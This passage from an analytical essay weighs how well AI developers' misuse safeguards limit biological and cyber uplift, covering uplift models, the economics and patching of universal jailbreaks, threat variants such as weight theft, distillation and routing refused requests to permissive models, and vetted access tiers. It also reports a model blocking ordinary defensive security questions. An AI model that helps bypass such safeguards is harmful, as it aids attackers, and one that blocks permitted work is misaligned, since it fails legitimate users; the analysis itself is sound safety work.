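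To turn this into a risk estimate, suppose there are 100 attempts a year and each success does 10 units of damage. The chance of success is 1% for a person without the model or with an incomplete set of answers, and 10% for someone with all 100 answers. Of the novices, 40 give up before day 20, 50 between day 20 and day 50, and 10 last longer. All these numbers are invented.

- **No assistant:** 100 × 1% × 10 = 10 units a year
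- **Assistant without safeguards:** (40 × 1% + 60 × 10%) × 10 = 64 units
- **Assistant with safeguards:** (90 × 1% + 10 × 10%) × 10 = 19 units

Uplift is 54 units without safeguards and 9 with them. (The formula as printed would set the baseline at 64 and the uplift at −45, as if releasing the safeguarded assistant prevented most of the harm in the world without it.)

The safeguards remove five-sixths of the uplift, but the ten most persistent people still get everything they want. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how many people are that persistent. If 30 novices instead of ten lasted beyond day 50, uplift would triple, even with the same safeguards and red team results.

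| Situation | Day on which a novice has all the answers | Novices who last that long | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 20 | 60 | 54 |
| Safeguards cost 30 days | 50 | 10 | 9 |
| Same safeguards, more persistent novices | 50 | 30 | 27 |
| A shared jailbreak cuts the cost to 5 days | 25 | 50 | 45 |

Clymer and colleagues rely on expert surveys to estimate how long a would-be attacker would persist. Red-teaming can't supply these estimates because it measures only how long the work takes.

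The table's last row shows why developers worry about universal jailbreaks. In Anthropic's public challenge, the final question took at least three hours even for people who had answered the other seven. At three hours each, 100 requests would take 300 hours, or 30 ten-hour days. A jailbreak that takes six hours to find and then works on every request adds less than a day in total. On a pathway that takes weeks, that delay barely hinders the user unless bans or repairs keep interrupting them.

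The model assumes that the assistant affects risk only through time, so fear of getting caught has no separate role, even though the safeguards in the example case include reporting the worst offenders to the police. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters but argue that it is still generally better than no model. They advise caution wherever a safety case is sensitive to the model's details. The persistence figure is one such detail, so a developer should publish a range of results for it instead of a single estimate.

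### Whether the test resembles the threat

The calculation also depends on which requests the red team tests. One premise in the example safety case is that these requests represent what a novice on pathway Y would ask. Anthropic's public challenge used questions about chemical weapons, although it informed classifiers that the company later deployed against biological ones. Biological misuse took AISI's testers about 30 times as long as other harmful content, which suggests that the subject matters a great deal, so a developer can't apply an estimate from one subject to another.

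Steps within a pathway can also differ in how well they are protected. Red-teamers in the example case may start with whichever requests are easiest, which makes the early part of the curve look worse than it would in a real project. That is a cautious choice, but it doesn't help if the list leaves out a weakly protected step. A list could miss a step like the theme in BioTIER that most models answered freely.

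A challenge with eight plainly dangerous questions also isn't a good test of whether somebody could get serious help by asking only about seemingly benign topics. Anthropic judged this unlikely, perhaps rightly, because it had designed its classifiers to block such attempts.

Another premise is that red-teamers are at least as capable as the novices they represent. Clymer and colleagues would pay contractors a flat wage plus a bonus for the risk they expose, drop the weakest performers, and also run a public bounty. In 2025, Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. It calculated that the top payment comes to $520 an hour for a skilled person who needs 50 hours. Individually, people who can earn that much are surely better at red-teaming than the average novice.

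But novices can use jailbreaks that more skilled people find. After a model is released, everyone who enjoys breaking models can try to break it, and many of them share what they find. If ten times as many people of the same ability had got as far as the 339 did in Anthropic's challenge, about 40 of them would have got the model to answer all eight questions, and a single public post would have been enough to help every novice. Clymer and colleagues therefore keep the red team working after release and let it use any jailbreak that novices could find or buy.

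Money also complicates this premise, because the novice in the example case may have up to $30,000, more than Anthropic's top bounty, and a seller might prefer the novice's offer. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer buys up jailbreaks whenever a novice could afford them. Anthropic considered a private sale unlikely, since the seller would have to deal only with people who kept the secret and the buyer would risk detection. It also hired firms to watch for such sales and said it might raise its bounties if jailbreaks proved to be worth more.

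### Whether repairs arrive in time

Testers eventually find a way through almost every restriction, so its strength depends partly on how quickly the developer repairs it. Anthropic said in 2025 that it could often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days, but that an attack exposing a fundamental weakness might require weeks or months of work. When the company retrained its classifiers on variations of the attacks from the first half of a red-teaming exercise, the success rate of attacks from the second half fell from 11% to 0.53%. A repair for known attacks can therefore also stop many later ones.

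From this evidence, Anthropic predicted that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on one day in every five to ten, or less. The share of days on which a restriction is open is roughly

share of days open = days to notice and repair ÷ days between new jailbreaks

If each repair takes five days, Anthropic's prediction implies a new public jailbreak every 25 to 50 days. If jailbreaks appeared at the same rate but repairs took three weeks, the restriction would be open to bypass between 42% and 84% of the time. The prediction therefore holds only if most weaknesses can be fixed quickly.

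A restriction that users can bypass one day in ten could still delay a long project considerably. If a novice can use only a fixed number of answers a day, as Clymer and colleagues assume, the 20 days of requests in the example would take about 200 days. Somebody with a private jailbreak wouldn't face this delay, because the developer can't fix a weakness it doesn't know about. Anthropic's main answer is that bug bounty participants, other red-teamers and people who post jailbreaks publicly are also looking for weaknesses. An attacker would have to find the weakness well before any of them did, which the company considered unlikely.

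Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly and completely disables the safeguards, to check whether the developer's one-month response time is short enough. Risk took three months to pass the threshold because people partway through their projects still needed time to finish.

The three-month figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because it comes from one set of example parameters and describes the total risk, not the time to the first success. In the invented example above, a novice who started on the day the jailbreak appeared would have all 100 answers on day 20, ten days before the developer's deadline. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people make an attempt. A well-publicised failure might lead more people to try, and the risk would then reach the threshold sooner.

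A developer also needs to know that its repair worked. After AISI broke GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, OpenAI made several updates, but the institute could not confirm that they worked. The six-hour figure remained the last independent measurement available to outsiders. Repeating the original test after each major repair would give them a current measurement.

### Holding back a release

The safest time to respond is before release, when no users have access to the model. The first of the three policies in the example case bars the developer from releasing an assistant whose estimated risk is above the threshold.

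In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models, delaying some launches, until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which it had found "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require." *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published by its chief executive on 30 November, set out principles for legislation and steps the company had already taken, including this pause. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes the passage on the pause.

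*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, separately from the release delay in its title, Anthropic put off training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights. Amodei said no incident had prompted the training delay. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others.

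The release pause is the more relevant decision for a narrow restriction because it shows a developer making release conditional on the strength of its classifiers. In May 2025, Anthropic argued that its safeguards were good enough for the model it was releasing. Eighteen months later, it judged that its classifiers were not good enough for future models. It could have reached that judgment even if the classifiers had not got worse.

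In the uplift model, for example, suppose a new AI model doubles the chance of success for a novice with all 100 answers, from 10% to 20%, while the safeguards still delay novices by 30 days. With ten people still lasting beyond day 50, the uplift rises from 9 units to 19. To bring it back to 9, the developer would have to slow novices enough that only about five of the 100 persisted to the end.

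## Cybersecurity as a harder case

A narrow restriction on sustained coaching suits biology because a novice's project is slow, takes many requests and ends with laboratory work. Few cyberattacks have all three features, and many have none. Clymer and colleagues warned that their safety case weakens for harms with many routes or rapid effects, and cybersecurity harms have both.

### How cyberattacks differ from biological ones

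Cyber harm can take many routes. Anthropic's published rules for the cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5 list nine kinds of prohibited activity, including extortion software and the sabotage of power or water systems, and nine kinds of high-risk work that security professionals also do with permission. Each is an activity rather than a whole pathway, and one attack may combine several. To defend C1, the scoping claim in the example safety case, a developer would have to show that only one of the many combinations could take the risk past the threshold. This would probably be very hard, since the study that split cyber harm into nine scenarios found that AI raised the risk in seven.

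The second difference is physical work. In the Boston trial, most novices couldn't finish the laboratory tasks, whatever help they had. Most attacks on software require no physical work, because the model's output can itself be the working tool. The attacker still faces defenders, who may notice an intrusion and stop it.

Harm can also come much faster. The one-month response time in the example case is too slow for an attack that takes hours. Defenders can also move faster, since a software company can send a patch to millions of machines in a day, which nobody can do with a vaccine.

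Attack and defence are also harder to tell apart in cybersecurity than in biology, because defensive work can involve carrying out an attack. Organisations hire penetration testers to find weaknesses in their systems by breaking into them, whereas a vaccine researcher doesn't have to start an outbreak. Anthropic says the legitimate case differs from the harmful one in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization", neither of which a classifier can verify from the request alone.

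### When the model does the work

The last difference affects the actor in the scoping claim. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that the company had decided not to release publicly. The model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, nearly all without human steering, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times.

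If an agent can do a task alone, the user's skill matters much less. Suppose in 100 attempts a novice succeeds once, an expert 30 times, and an agent working for either of them 40 times. The novice gains 39 successes and the expert 10, but both end up equally dangerous. The novice no longer asks the long series of questions that made the biological pathway recognisable.

Trials with human participants have so far looked at other questions. *Beyond Automation* (2026) describes a controlled study of penetration testing with 40 people, whom the researchers paired mainly by experience. One randomly chosen person in each pair got a coding agent running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and the other had to work without any language model. The researchers combined the accepted findings of all 40 people and of an agent working alone into a list of 128 distinct findings, and security experts rated the severity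 of each.

Including the agent is useful because it lets researchers test whether the human adds anything. But because participants are paired by experience, the study measures what a model adds for testers of similar skill rather than whether a beginner can catch up with a professional. The sample is also small. With 20 people per group, an ordinary comparison would reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.9 standard deviations, although pairing should improve on that.

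Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) studied defence in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, in which 34 participants tried to spot phishing emails (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving something away) and 24 tried to detect intrusions. With a language model's help, participants raised fewer false alarms about emails and missed fewer intrusions. They also showed some sign of learning when they went on to work alone. So models can help non-experts with security work, but someone who has become better at recognising an attack can't necessarily carry one out.

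Neither study measures how far a novice gets through an attack with a model's help. To justify leaving some cyber pathways open on the grounds that novices gain little there, a developer would need a trial that measures this. It would also need to show that the agent couldn't complete those pathways by itself.

### Where developers draw the line

Anthropic started with novices in biology, but its draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks puts more weight on experts. The scale runs from 0 to 4, and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. One of its four axes measures how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, and the top score is for output that matches domain experts or significantly speeds them up. Another is higher when the model does more of the work, so that a person needs less effort and skill with language models to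 turn the jailbreak into a working attack. The other two cover how many tasks the jailbreak works on and how easily attackers could obtain it.

The scale rates jailbreaks and isn't a capability threshold for models, but it shows which kinds of help worry the company most. OpenAI's decisions also concern more than novices. It slowed the release of Astra over the model's cyber capabilities. Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits* reports that it also limited a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to vetted users.

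For Fable 5, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four classes. The classifiers should block prohibited uses, which help attackers far more than defenders. They should also block high-risk dual use, such as penetration testing, until Anthropic can better restrict access to trusted users. Low-risk dual use tends to help defenders more than attackers, and Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests, but it still blocks "a large fraction" as a safety margin. The benign class includes debugging, patching software, investigating incidents and analysing how malicious software works.

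Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities, or security flaws, that other widely available models can't find, and to let it find the rest. Its example is Log4Shell, a notorious flaw. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell in December 2021 would have been serious, but one that does so now rates zero, because every scanner detects the flaw.

This makes sense for a single decision, since blocking help that attackers can get elsewhere mostly hurts defenders. But the limit loosens whenever a rival releases a stronger model. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, also ties its limit to what rivals have released. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot doesn't want its open weights to extend the frontier of cyber capability, and that the company says its latest model remains behind proprietary ones that have been public for at least three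 months. Together, such rules allow the gradual "boiling frog" rise in risk that Ziosi and colleagues warn of.

Anthropic offers vetted access to people whose work its restrictions would otherwise block. It first gave Mythos Preview to eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits so that they could find and repair flaws before models this capable became widespread. In October, it replaced this arrangement with the three tiers described in its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

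| Tier | Work it opens up | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether reported flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, development of attack tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
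| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None; the US government takes part in the review |

Every tier prohibits some activities, including extortion, mass destruction of data and damage in the physical world. Members must normally let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse. Applicants for Red Team Access must attest to background checks, and in-house testing teams must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Checking identity alone wouldn't be enough, because someone qualified to test a client's network could also break into a stranger's.

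These restrictions no longer rely on a claim about novices to set their scope. Anthropic blocks high-risk work for the general public but allows some of it for people it has vetted. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that on 8 December the company also said it would block all customers from using Claude to work on breaking encryption, after reports that the US National Security Agency had pressed AI companies to curb such research.

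### Removing hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Developers can't vet the users of open-weight models, so Moonshot AI tried to limit the ability itself in Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the stages in which a developer shapes a finished base model.

Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as this training increased. By Maier's account, the company traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks among the exercises for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It removed both and kept the general coding tasks. It then compared the released model with a version trained with both included. In the test, an agent tries to build working exploits for recently disclosed flaws in real software,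 given the source code and a short hint. A task counts as solved if the agent succeeds within three attempts.

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model solved 81% of the tasks, while the version without the cuts solved 90.5%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, and a rival open model, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, had solved 85.7%. The cuts therefore removed 9.5 of the about 57 percentage points that the new model would have gained over Kimi K3, or a sixth of the improvement.

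Even that sixth is uncertain. The four scores are consistent with solving 19, 17, 7 and 18 of 21 tasks. The number of tasks could also be a multiple of 21, but if it is 21, the model solved two fewer tasks after the data was removed, which could easily be luck. The rise from 7 tasks to 17 is much harder to attribute to chance.

Even if the drop is taken at face value, it would be a weak obstacle, because an attacker can try again. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, the scores would imply a success rate per attempt of about 54% without the cuts and 43% with them. With five attempts per task instead of three, the released model would solve about 94% of the tasks, more than the version without the cuts solved in three. This probably overstates the benefit of retrying, because real tasks vary in difficulty and the model may never solve some of them.

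The most likely explanation is that attacking software and writing it require overlapping skills. Programmers who repair software read unfamiliar code, work out how it could fail and test their ideas, and attackers do much the same. If so, removing security material from training would take away some specialised knowledge but leave the underlying ability in place. Kimi K3.1 Pro remained a strong coder, scoring 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. In biology, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues had more success with filtering, but they tested factual knowledge in small models trained from scratch. Moonshot made its cuts late in training, so they would have left in place whatever the base model had already learned about security. Earlier and more thorough filtering might work better.

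A single exploit test can't show how separable the skills are. The agent gets a hint, so the test is weak evidence of whether it can find flaws unaided, and building an exploit is only one part of an attack. Judging how selective the removal was would also require comparing the two versions on ordinary programming and defensive work. Average scores can hide large gaps. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, found K3 well below the leading models. TechInformed reports that K3 scored 32% overall on an exploit benchmark but fully solved none of the 41 tasks on part of the Chrome browser, where the strongest comparison models solved 20 on average.

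Outside tests of whole attacks give a better idea of what remained after the cuts. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares Kimi with Mythos 5, Anthropic's restricted model of June 2026, on simulated corporate networks. Martin reports that Kimi completed the attack on the first network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither completed the attack on the hardest network, though two newer OpenAI models had. Kimi refused nothing, and each successful attack cost about $42. At that price, the novice in the example safety case, with up to $30,000, could pay for about 700 runs.

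Ten attempts are too few to show which of the two models is better. No one was defending the networks, so AISI doesn't conclude that either model could break into a well-protected one. But an open model with some of its hacking data removed performed about as well as one that Anthropic had made available only by application. In July, AISI had estimated that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, and it considers the new results broadly consistent with that. A restriction on a closed model therefore gives defenders roughly that long to prepare.

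### Whether restrictions slow the repair of flaws

Defenders complain that the restrictions waste some of this time. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported in April that security researchers using Claude were getting blocked partway through their work. Once something in a conversation triggered the safeguards, even a simple follow-up could fail, and the researcher had to start again. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) describes a block on a question about new settings in Git, a common tool for tracking changes to code. AppSec Santa (2026) reports that Claude wouldn't discuss the technical details of a worm, a program that spreads by itself, that was targeting users of Claude's own coding tool.

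These are individual complaints, and they don't show how often blocks delay a repair. But blocks do affect which tools researchers choose. *Beyond Automation* used its DeepSeek setup partly because it could do authorised testing "without frequent safety-related interruptions".

The defenders' argument is about relative speed. For a flaw that both sides are looking for,

days exposed = day users install the repair − day attackers can use the flaw

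If attackers would be ready on day 12 and users would install a repair on day 20, users would be exposed for eight days. A restriction that slows attackers by ten days and defenders by two would remove that exposure. But if the attackers switch to an unrestricted model and lose no time, the restriction would lengthen the exposure to ten days. Moonshot makes a related case for open weights, which it says help teams check old code that rarely gets a security review.

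Anthropic replies that it leaves most defensive work open. Its rules allow secure programming, repairs to known flaws and searches for flaws that other models can already find. Anthropic agrees with the long-standing view among security experts that finding and responsibly disclosing flaws helps defenders more than attackers. But it blocks automatic exploit generation because attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a public report of a flaw or from the repair itself. Project Glasswing also gave a head start to the organisations behind much of the world's critical software, which matters more to most users than whether every researcher has access.

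The reply is convincing for large organisations but weaker for everyone else. The October tiers address some of the complaints from the spring. Individuals can now apply for Defense Access and expect a decision within about two days, although Anthropic warns that approved members may still run into blocks on permitted work. But a small testing firm without recognised credentials needs a business registration at least a year old and two certified testers to qualify for Red Team Access. In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Mythos, though people around the world maintain important software. Independent researchers who build exploits to prove that flaws are real can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, but they can't apply for the Anthropic tier that allows this work.

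## What a novice-pathway restriction leaves uncovered

Even if a developer's restriction stopped every novice from getting sustained help with a biological weapon from its model, the model could still add risk by helping people with scientific training, or by helping anyone along a route the restriction doesn't cover. People could also use another developer's model. In 2026, Anthropic published trials with trained scientists and accounts of real misuse, so outsiders can now say more about how serious these gaps are.

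### Trained scientists

The clearest controlled result comes from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave biologists with PhDs, but no background in weapons or biodefence, 16 hours to write a full protocol for a difficult, previously published virology procedure. Graders checked for 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

Of the biologists who wrote protocols, six had only the internet, ten had the older Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview. Protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6, and were significantly better than the internet group's. The best protocol still had two critical failures, and Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable, so the model helped the biologists but did not get them to a workable plan.

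The card lists 28 people and five attempts by the model alone. Secondary accounts describe all 33 as biologists and report scores of 0.64 with the model and 0.37 without it, but the card's text compares the groups by critical failures instead. The model's solo attempts averaged 4.0 failures, slightly fewer than the biologists averaged with its help. Five attempts are too few to show which did better, but they raise the possibility that the biologists added little.

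The trial covers a trained person working on something already known, a combination that fits neither of Anthropic's two thresholds neatly. Classifiers aimed at known weapons should still block such a person, so the larger gap is help with new weapons.

Some of the evidence comes from a harmless exercise. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic asked six teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were generalists. Teams with generalists took the top two places for both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the work, which took 16 hours, would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

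If all six teams had been equally good, generalists would have taken the top two places 20% of the time by chance. Anthropic ran a similar exercise in September with five teams using Mythos 5.1. The specialists came out marginally ahead, although graders couldn't reliably tell who had done which work. Both results are consistent with a model that makes a generalist nearly as useful as a specialist. Neither exercise had a group without the model, so neither measured uplift directly.

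Anthropic concluded in June that Mythos 5 could probably speed up expert teams developing new biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". This is hard to reconcile with the claim that restrictions need only cover novices.

In 2025, Anthropic aimed its safeguards mostly at novices trying to recreate known weapons. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company's report on malicious users, explains that tests had shown its 2025 models to be well below the level at which they could help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. This reasoning was sound for those models but stopped applying as later ones improved. The company's main responses are the broader classifiers on Claude Fable 5 and the vetting programmes for researchers.

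### Whether experts or novices matter more

Some people who study biological risk think developers put too much weight on novices. They argue that experts can benefit from a better model sooner because they know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer. By the time a novice can finish a dangerous project, people with partial training may have been using the same model abilities for years. A threshold based on novices' success would then give a late warning. Past attackers also included trained people. The Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo had members with science degrees, and a senior biodefence researcher probably carried out the 2001 letter attacks in the United States.

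Anthropic's counterargument is that novices far outnumber experts. In the United States, about one person in 1,500 has a doctorate in biology. If attackers were equally common and equally damaging in both groups, raising every expert's chance of success by 15 percentage points would add as much risk as raising every novice's by 0.01 points.

No trial of a practical size could detect an increase of 0.01 points, so a developer can't use a null result in a novice trial to show that experts are now the larger problem. But the increase for novices could also be exactly zero, if they can't complete a necessary step even with the model. In that case, the number of novices doesn't matter until a better model or tool gets them past that step.

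The two arguments are compatible if they apply at different times. Experts would account for most of the added risk while novices still fail, but novices could account for more of it once the model can guide them through the whole process. This favours testing experts first, because their results give an earlier warning, but it doesn't justify removing restrictions on novices.

Evidence about whether novices or experts gain more is mixed. Several experts who tested Mythos Preview concluded that it helped most where the user knew least, although one warned that people may just be missing errors outside their own field. Tests of Mythos 5.1 support that warning. Anthropic found that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its mistakes more often, while others carried them forward. Novices may therefore be getting less usable help than they think.

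All these exercises produced written work. No controlled trial appears to have measured how much a model helps experts at the laboratory bench. Such a trial would be difficult partly because experts vary widely, since a recent graduate and a professor with twenty years of experience could both qualify. Researchers could deal with this by running a crossover trial. Each expert would do two matched tasks, one with the model and one without, and half would start with the model.

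Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 8 points between people and 6 points between one person's attempts. An ordinary trial would need about 126 experts to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gain, while a crossover trial would need about 23. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* asks Anthropic to expand its human trials and develop new tests with outside groups. A laboratory crossover trial would be a good candidate.

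### State-backed research

States have money, laboratories and trained staff, so they don't fit the novice pathway. Anthropic's misuse report describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons, several of them on state-backed projects. The company withheld the scientists' names and said it wasn't claiming that any of them intended harm.

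Anthropic's classifiers worked best on the two cases closest to the restricted topics. One began with a grant application for work at a military research institute to make a virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The classifiers blocked those requests. In the other, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about adapting a virus to mammals, but the classifiers restricted the work to some of Anthropic's weakest models. The company judged that the researcher got only limited help, mostly with data analysis and study design.

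In two cases involving toxins, projects with therapeutic aims used methods that could also produce harmful compounds, and the work proceeded "largely unimpeded" by the classifiers. Anthropic says "This was by design", because the classifiers were meant to stop novices from getting help with known, potentially catastrophic weapons. These cases are the most direct published evidence that a restriction aimed at novices does not cover expert work.

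Covert use of AI is fairly weak evidence of danger. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who reviewed the company's report before publication, told The New York Times (*Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*) that the report gave real-world support to concerns about covert use of advanced AI. But these users could also have had an innocent reason to hide, because they lived in places where Anthropic doesn't offer its service.

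Anthropic now believes that vetted access is the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities. But vetting works badly against states, because a state can give its scientists real posts at real institutions. The researcher working on adaptation to mammals had a credible post. Even an honest applicant may not know what the work is for. Most of the thousands of scientists in the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme thought they were doing basic or defensive research. A vetting programme would have to consider each applicant's institution and its funders, and keep checking how members use the model after admitting them.

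### Seven ways to the same help

Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report lists seven "threat variants", ways someone might get dangerous help despite the ASL-3 protections. The variants differ mostly in how the attacker gets access. The analysis assumes throughout that the attacker needs weeks or months of guidance and wants the kind of weapon the classifiers cover.

| How the attacker gets help | Anthropic's assessment in 2025 |
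|---|---|
| 1. Uses a publicly known universal jailbreak | The most likely route, but such jailbreaks are hard to find and quick to repair |
| 2. Finds a private universal jailbreak | Unlikely, because others would probably find and report it first |
| 3. Gets a private jailbreak from someone else | Unlikely, because the seller must keep the secret and the buyer risks detection |
| 4. Exploits a trusted user's exemption | Unlikely, because of vetting, monitoring and security requirements |
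| 5. Steals the model | Very hard for the vast majority of attackers |
| 6. Uses a copy that another attacker stole and shared | Unlikely, because Anthropic would probably notice and get it shut down |
| 7. Gets significant help in some other way, such as through harmless-looking questions | Unlikely, because the classifiers should block such attempts |

Several of these assessments have since changed. By February 2026, Anthropic had raised its top bounty for a universal jailbreak from $26,000 to $45,000. This exceeds the $30,000 budget of the novice in the example safety case, which makes selling a jailbreak privately to such a novice less attractive. But Anthropic had also scaled back the slower monitoring it once ran alongside its main classifiers, because the results weren't useful enough to act on. The toxin cases suggest that harmless-looking questions from trained people are a larger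 gap than Anthropic thought in 2025.

Exemptions have become more important as their numbers have grown. In February, one life sciences company could use up to 10,000, and a few hundred other people had exemptions. Anthropic was also willing to serve its models without the classifiers on isolated US government networks to anyone with the right clearance. To limit misuse, it began granting exemptions at large organisations to named individuals instead of everyone, and began checking whether an organisation's activities could increase the risk of harm.

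A developer can also create an exemption by mistake or neglect. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers didn't run on those conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. The gap lasted eleven months, although premise C3 of the example safety case requires the safeguards to stay in place throughout deployment. The gap doesn't show that anyone misused the model, and contractors aren't anonymous members of the public. A developer could test for such gaps by regularly sending harmless marked requests through every route into the model and checking that the classifiers respond.

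Stealing a model's weights would let someone use it without the safeguards. Anthropic designed its ASL-3 security to stop most attackers, but not sophisticated insiders or attackers with state backing. In June, Anthropic wrote that a determined and highly capable state could have "a significant chance" of getting Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, though it didn't think states were making this a priority. Restricting what users can ask doesn't prevent theft, but better protection of the weights and tighter control over which employees can access them would help.

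The 2025 list doesn't include distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs. This can transfer abilities without anyone stealing the weights. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million distillation exchanges between May and July 2026 to people connected with the Chinese company Alibaba. Anthropic says distillation can help a model gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects, and that Claude's safeguards don't transfer with them. If so, a classifier that blocks every dangerous biology question would still not stop another developer from acquiring part of the model's ability to answer them. Developers can ban the accounts involved, but the case for restricting access then extends well beyond biology.

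### Short exchanges and other weapons

Anthropic conceded in 2025 that it offered less protection against short exchanges and other kinds of weapon. It accepted this for short exchanges because it expected attackers to need continuing advice. One of its September cases makes that expectation less certain. In about an hour, a user had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application for research on how certain viruses evade the immune system, including the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plan. The classifiers let the work through because it focused on weakening a virus. The case shows that a session can now produce work that once took much longer. However, the user had access to a state-associated laboratory, so the case doesn't show what a novice could do with such a plan.

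Classifiers have to catch a one-hour exchange the first time. Researchers could estimate how much this matters by assigning three groups of novices the same harmless project, giving one group a model for one afternoon, another the same model throughout, and the third no model. If the first two groups did about equally well, and both did better than the third, developers would have to stop treating how long someone uses a model as a sign of danger.

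Chemical weapons received less attention for a different reason. In February, Anthropic said an attacker would probably have to combine many smaller chemical attacks to reach a catastrophic scale, which would give the authorities chances to intervene. This argument is about the scale of the harm and doesn't imply that the model helps less with chemical weapons. Chemical experts testing Mythos 5 rated its help at or near the level of a specialist, above the median rating from biologists. Ratings for Mythos 5.1 were less consistent. Two chemists compared it to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it zero.

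A developer that measured harm by California's threshold of more than 50 deaths couldn't rely on the same argument, since a single chemical attack could exceed that number. The developer would need separate evidence about chemical pathways and probably separate classifiers. By April, Anthropic was blocking some high-priority chemical weapons content that had no significant legitimate use.

### When another model will answer

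A restriction on one company's model affects total risk only to the extent that blocked users can't get equivalent help elsewhere. Open-weight models are the most obvious alternative, because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards. Some models don't need modifying. BioTIER found that DeepSeek-V3.1 answered nearly all of the restricted prompts it was given.

The example safety case left open whether blocked people would switch pathways. Anthropic's first September case gives direct evidence of people switching models. The scientist's grant application had come through an unauthorised platform that served dozens of life scientists. Its developer had set it up to send a competitor's model the sensitive requests that Claude would refuse. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the operator regained access within days and sent more biology requests to permissive models.

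The argument for restricting a leading model anyway is that the alternatives are weaker. If all the blocked users switch, the benefit is

reduction in risk = attempts × damage × (chance with the restricted model − chance with the best alternative)

Suppose there are 100 attempts a year, each success does 10 units of damage, and people have a 10% chance of success with the unrestricted leading model, 6% with the best open model and 1% with neither. Without the open model, restricting the leading model would prevent 90 units of expected harm a year. With the open model available, the restriction prevents 40. Once open models also offer a 10% chance, it prevents none, unless the leading model has improved by then.

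A restriction can reduce risk even when nobody gives up. The researcher who ended up on Anthropic's weaker models kept working but, in the company's judgement, got substantially less help than a stronger model would have provided.

How long the benefit lasts depends on how far behind open models are. In July, the AI Security Institute estimated the gap at four to seven months, but that was for cyber tasks. In biology, test scores from the open-weight model Beam suggest that open models are already well past the median expert in practical knowledge. These tests are weak evidence of performance on long research projects, where a leading model could have a much larger advantage. To judge how much a biological restriction achieves, a developer would need to test open models on those projects too.

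Restrictions can also make misuse harder to detect when blocked users switch to other models. Anthropic found its September cases because the work passed through its systems. If a blocked scientist moves to a model running on private computers, nobody outside can see the requests. Fewer blocked requests at one company therefore may not indicate fewer attempts, though this isn't a good reason to answer dangerous questions just to monitor who asks them.

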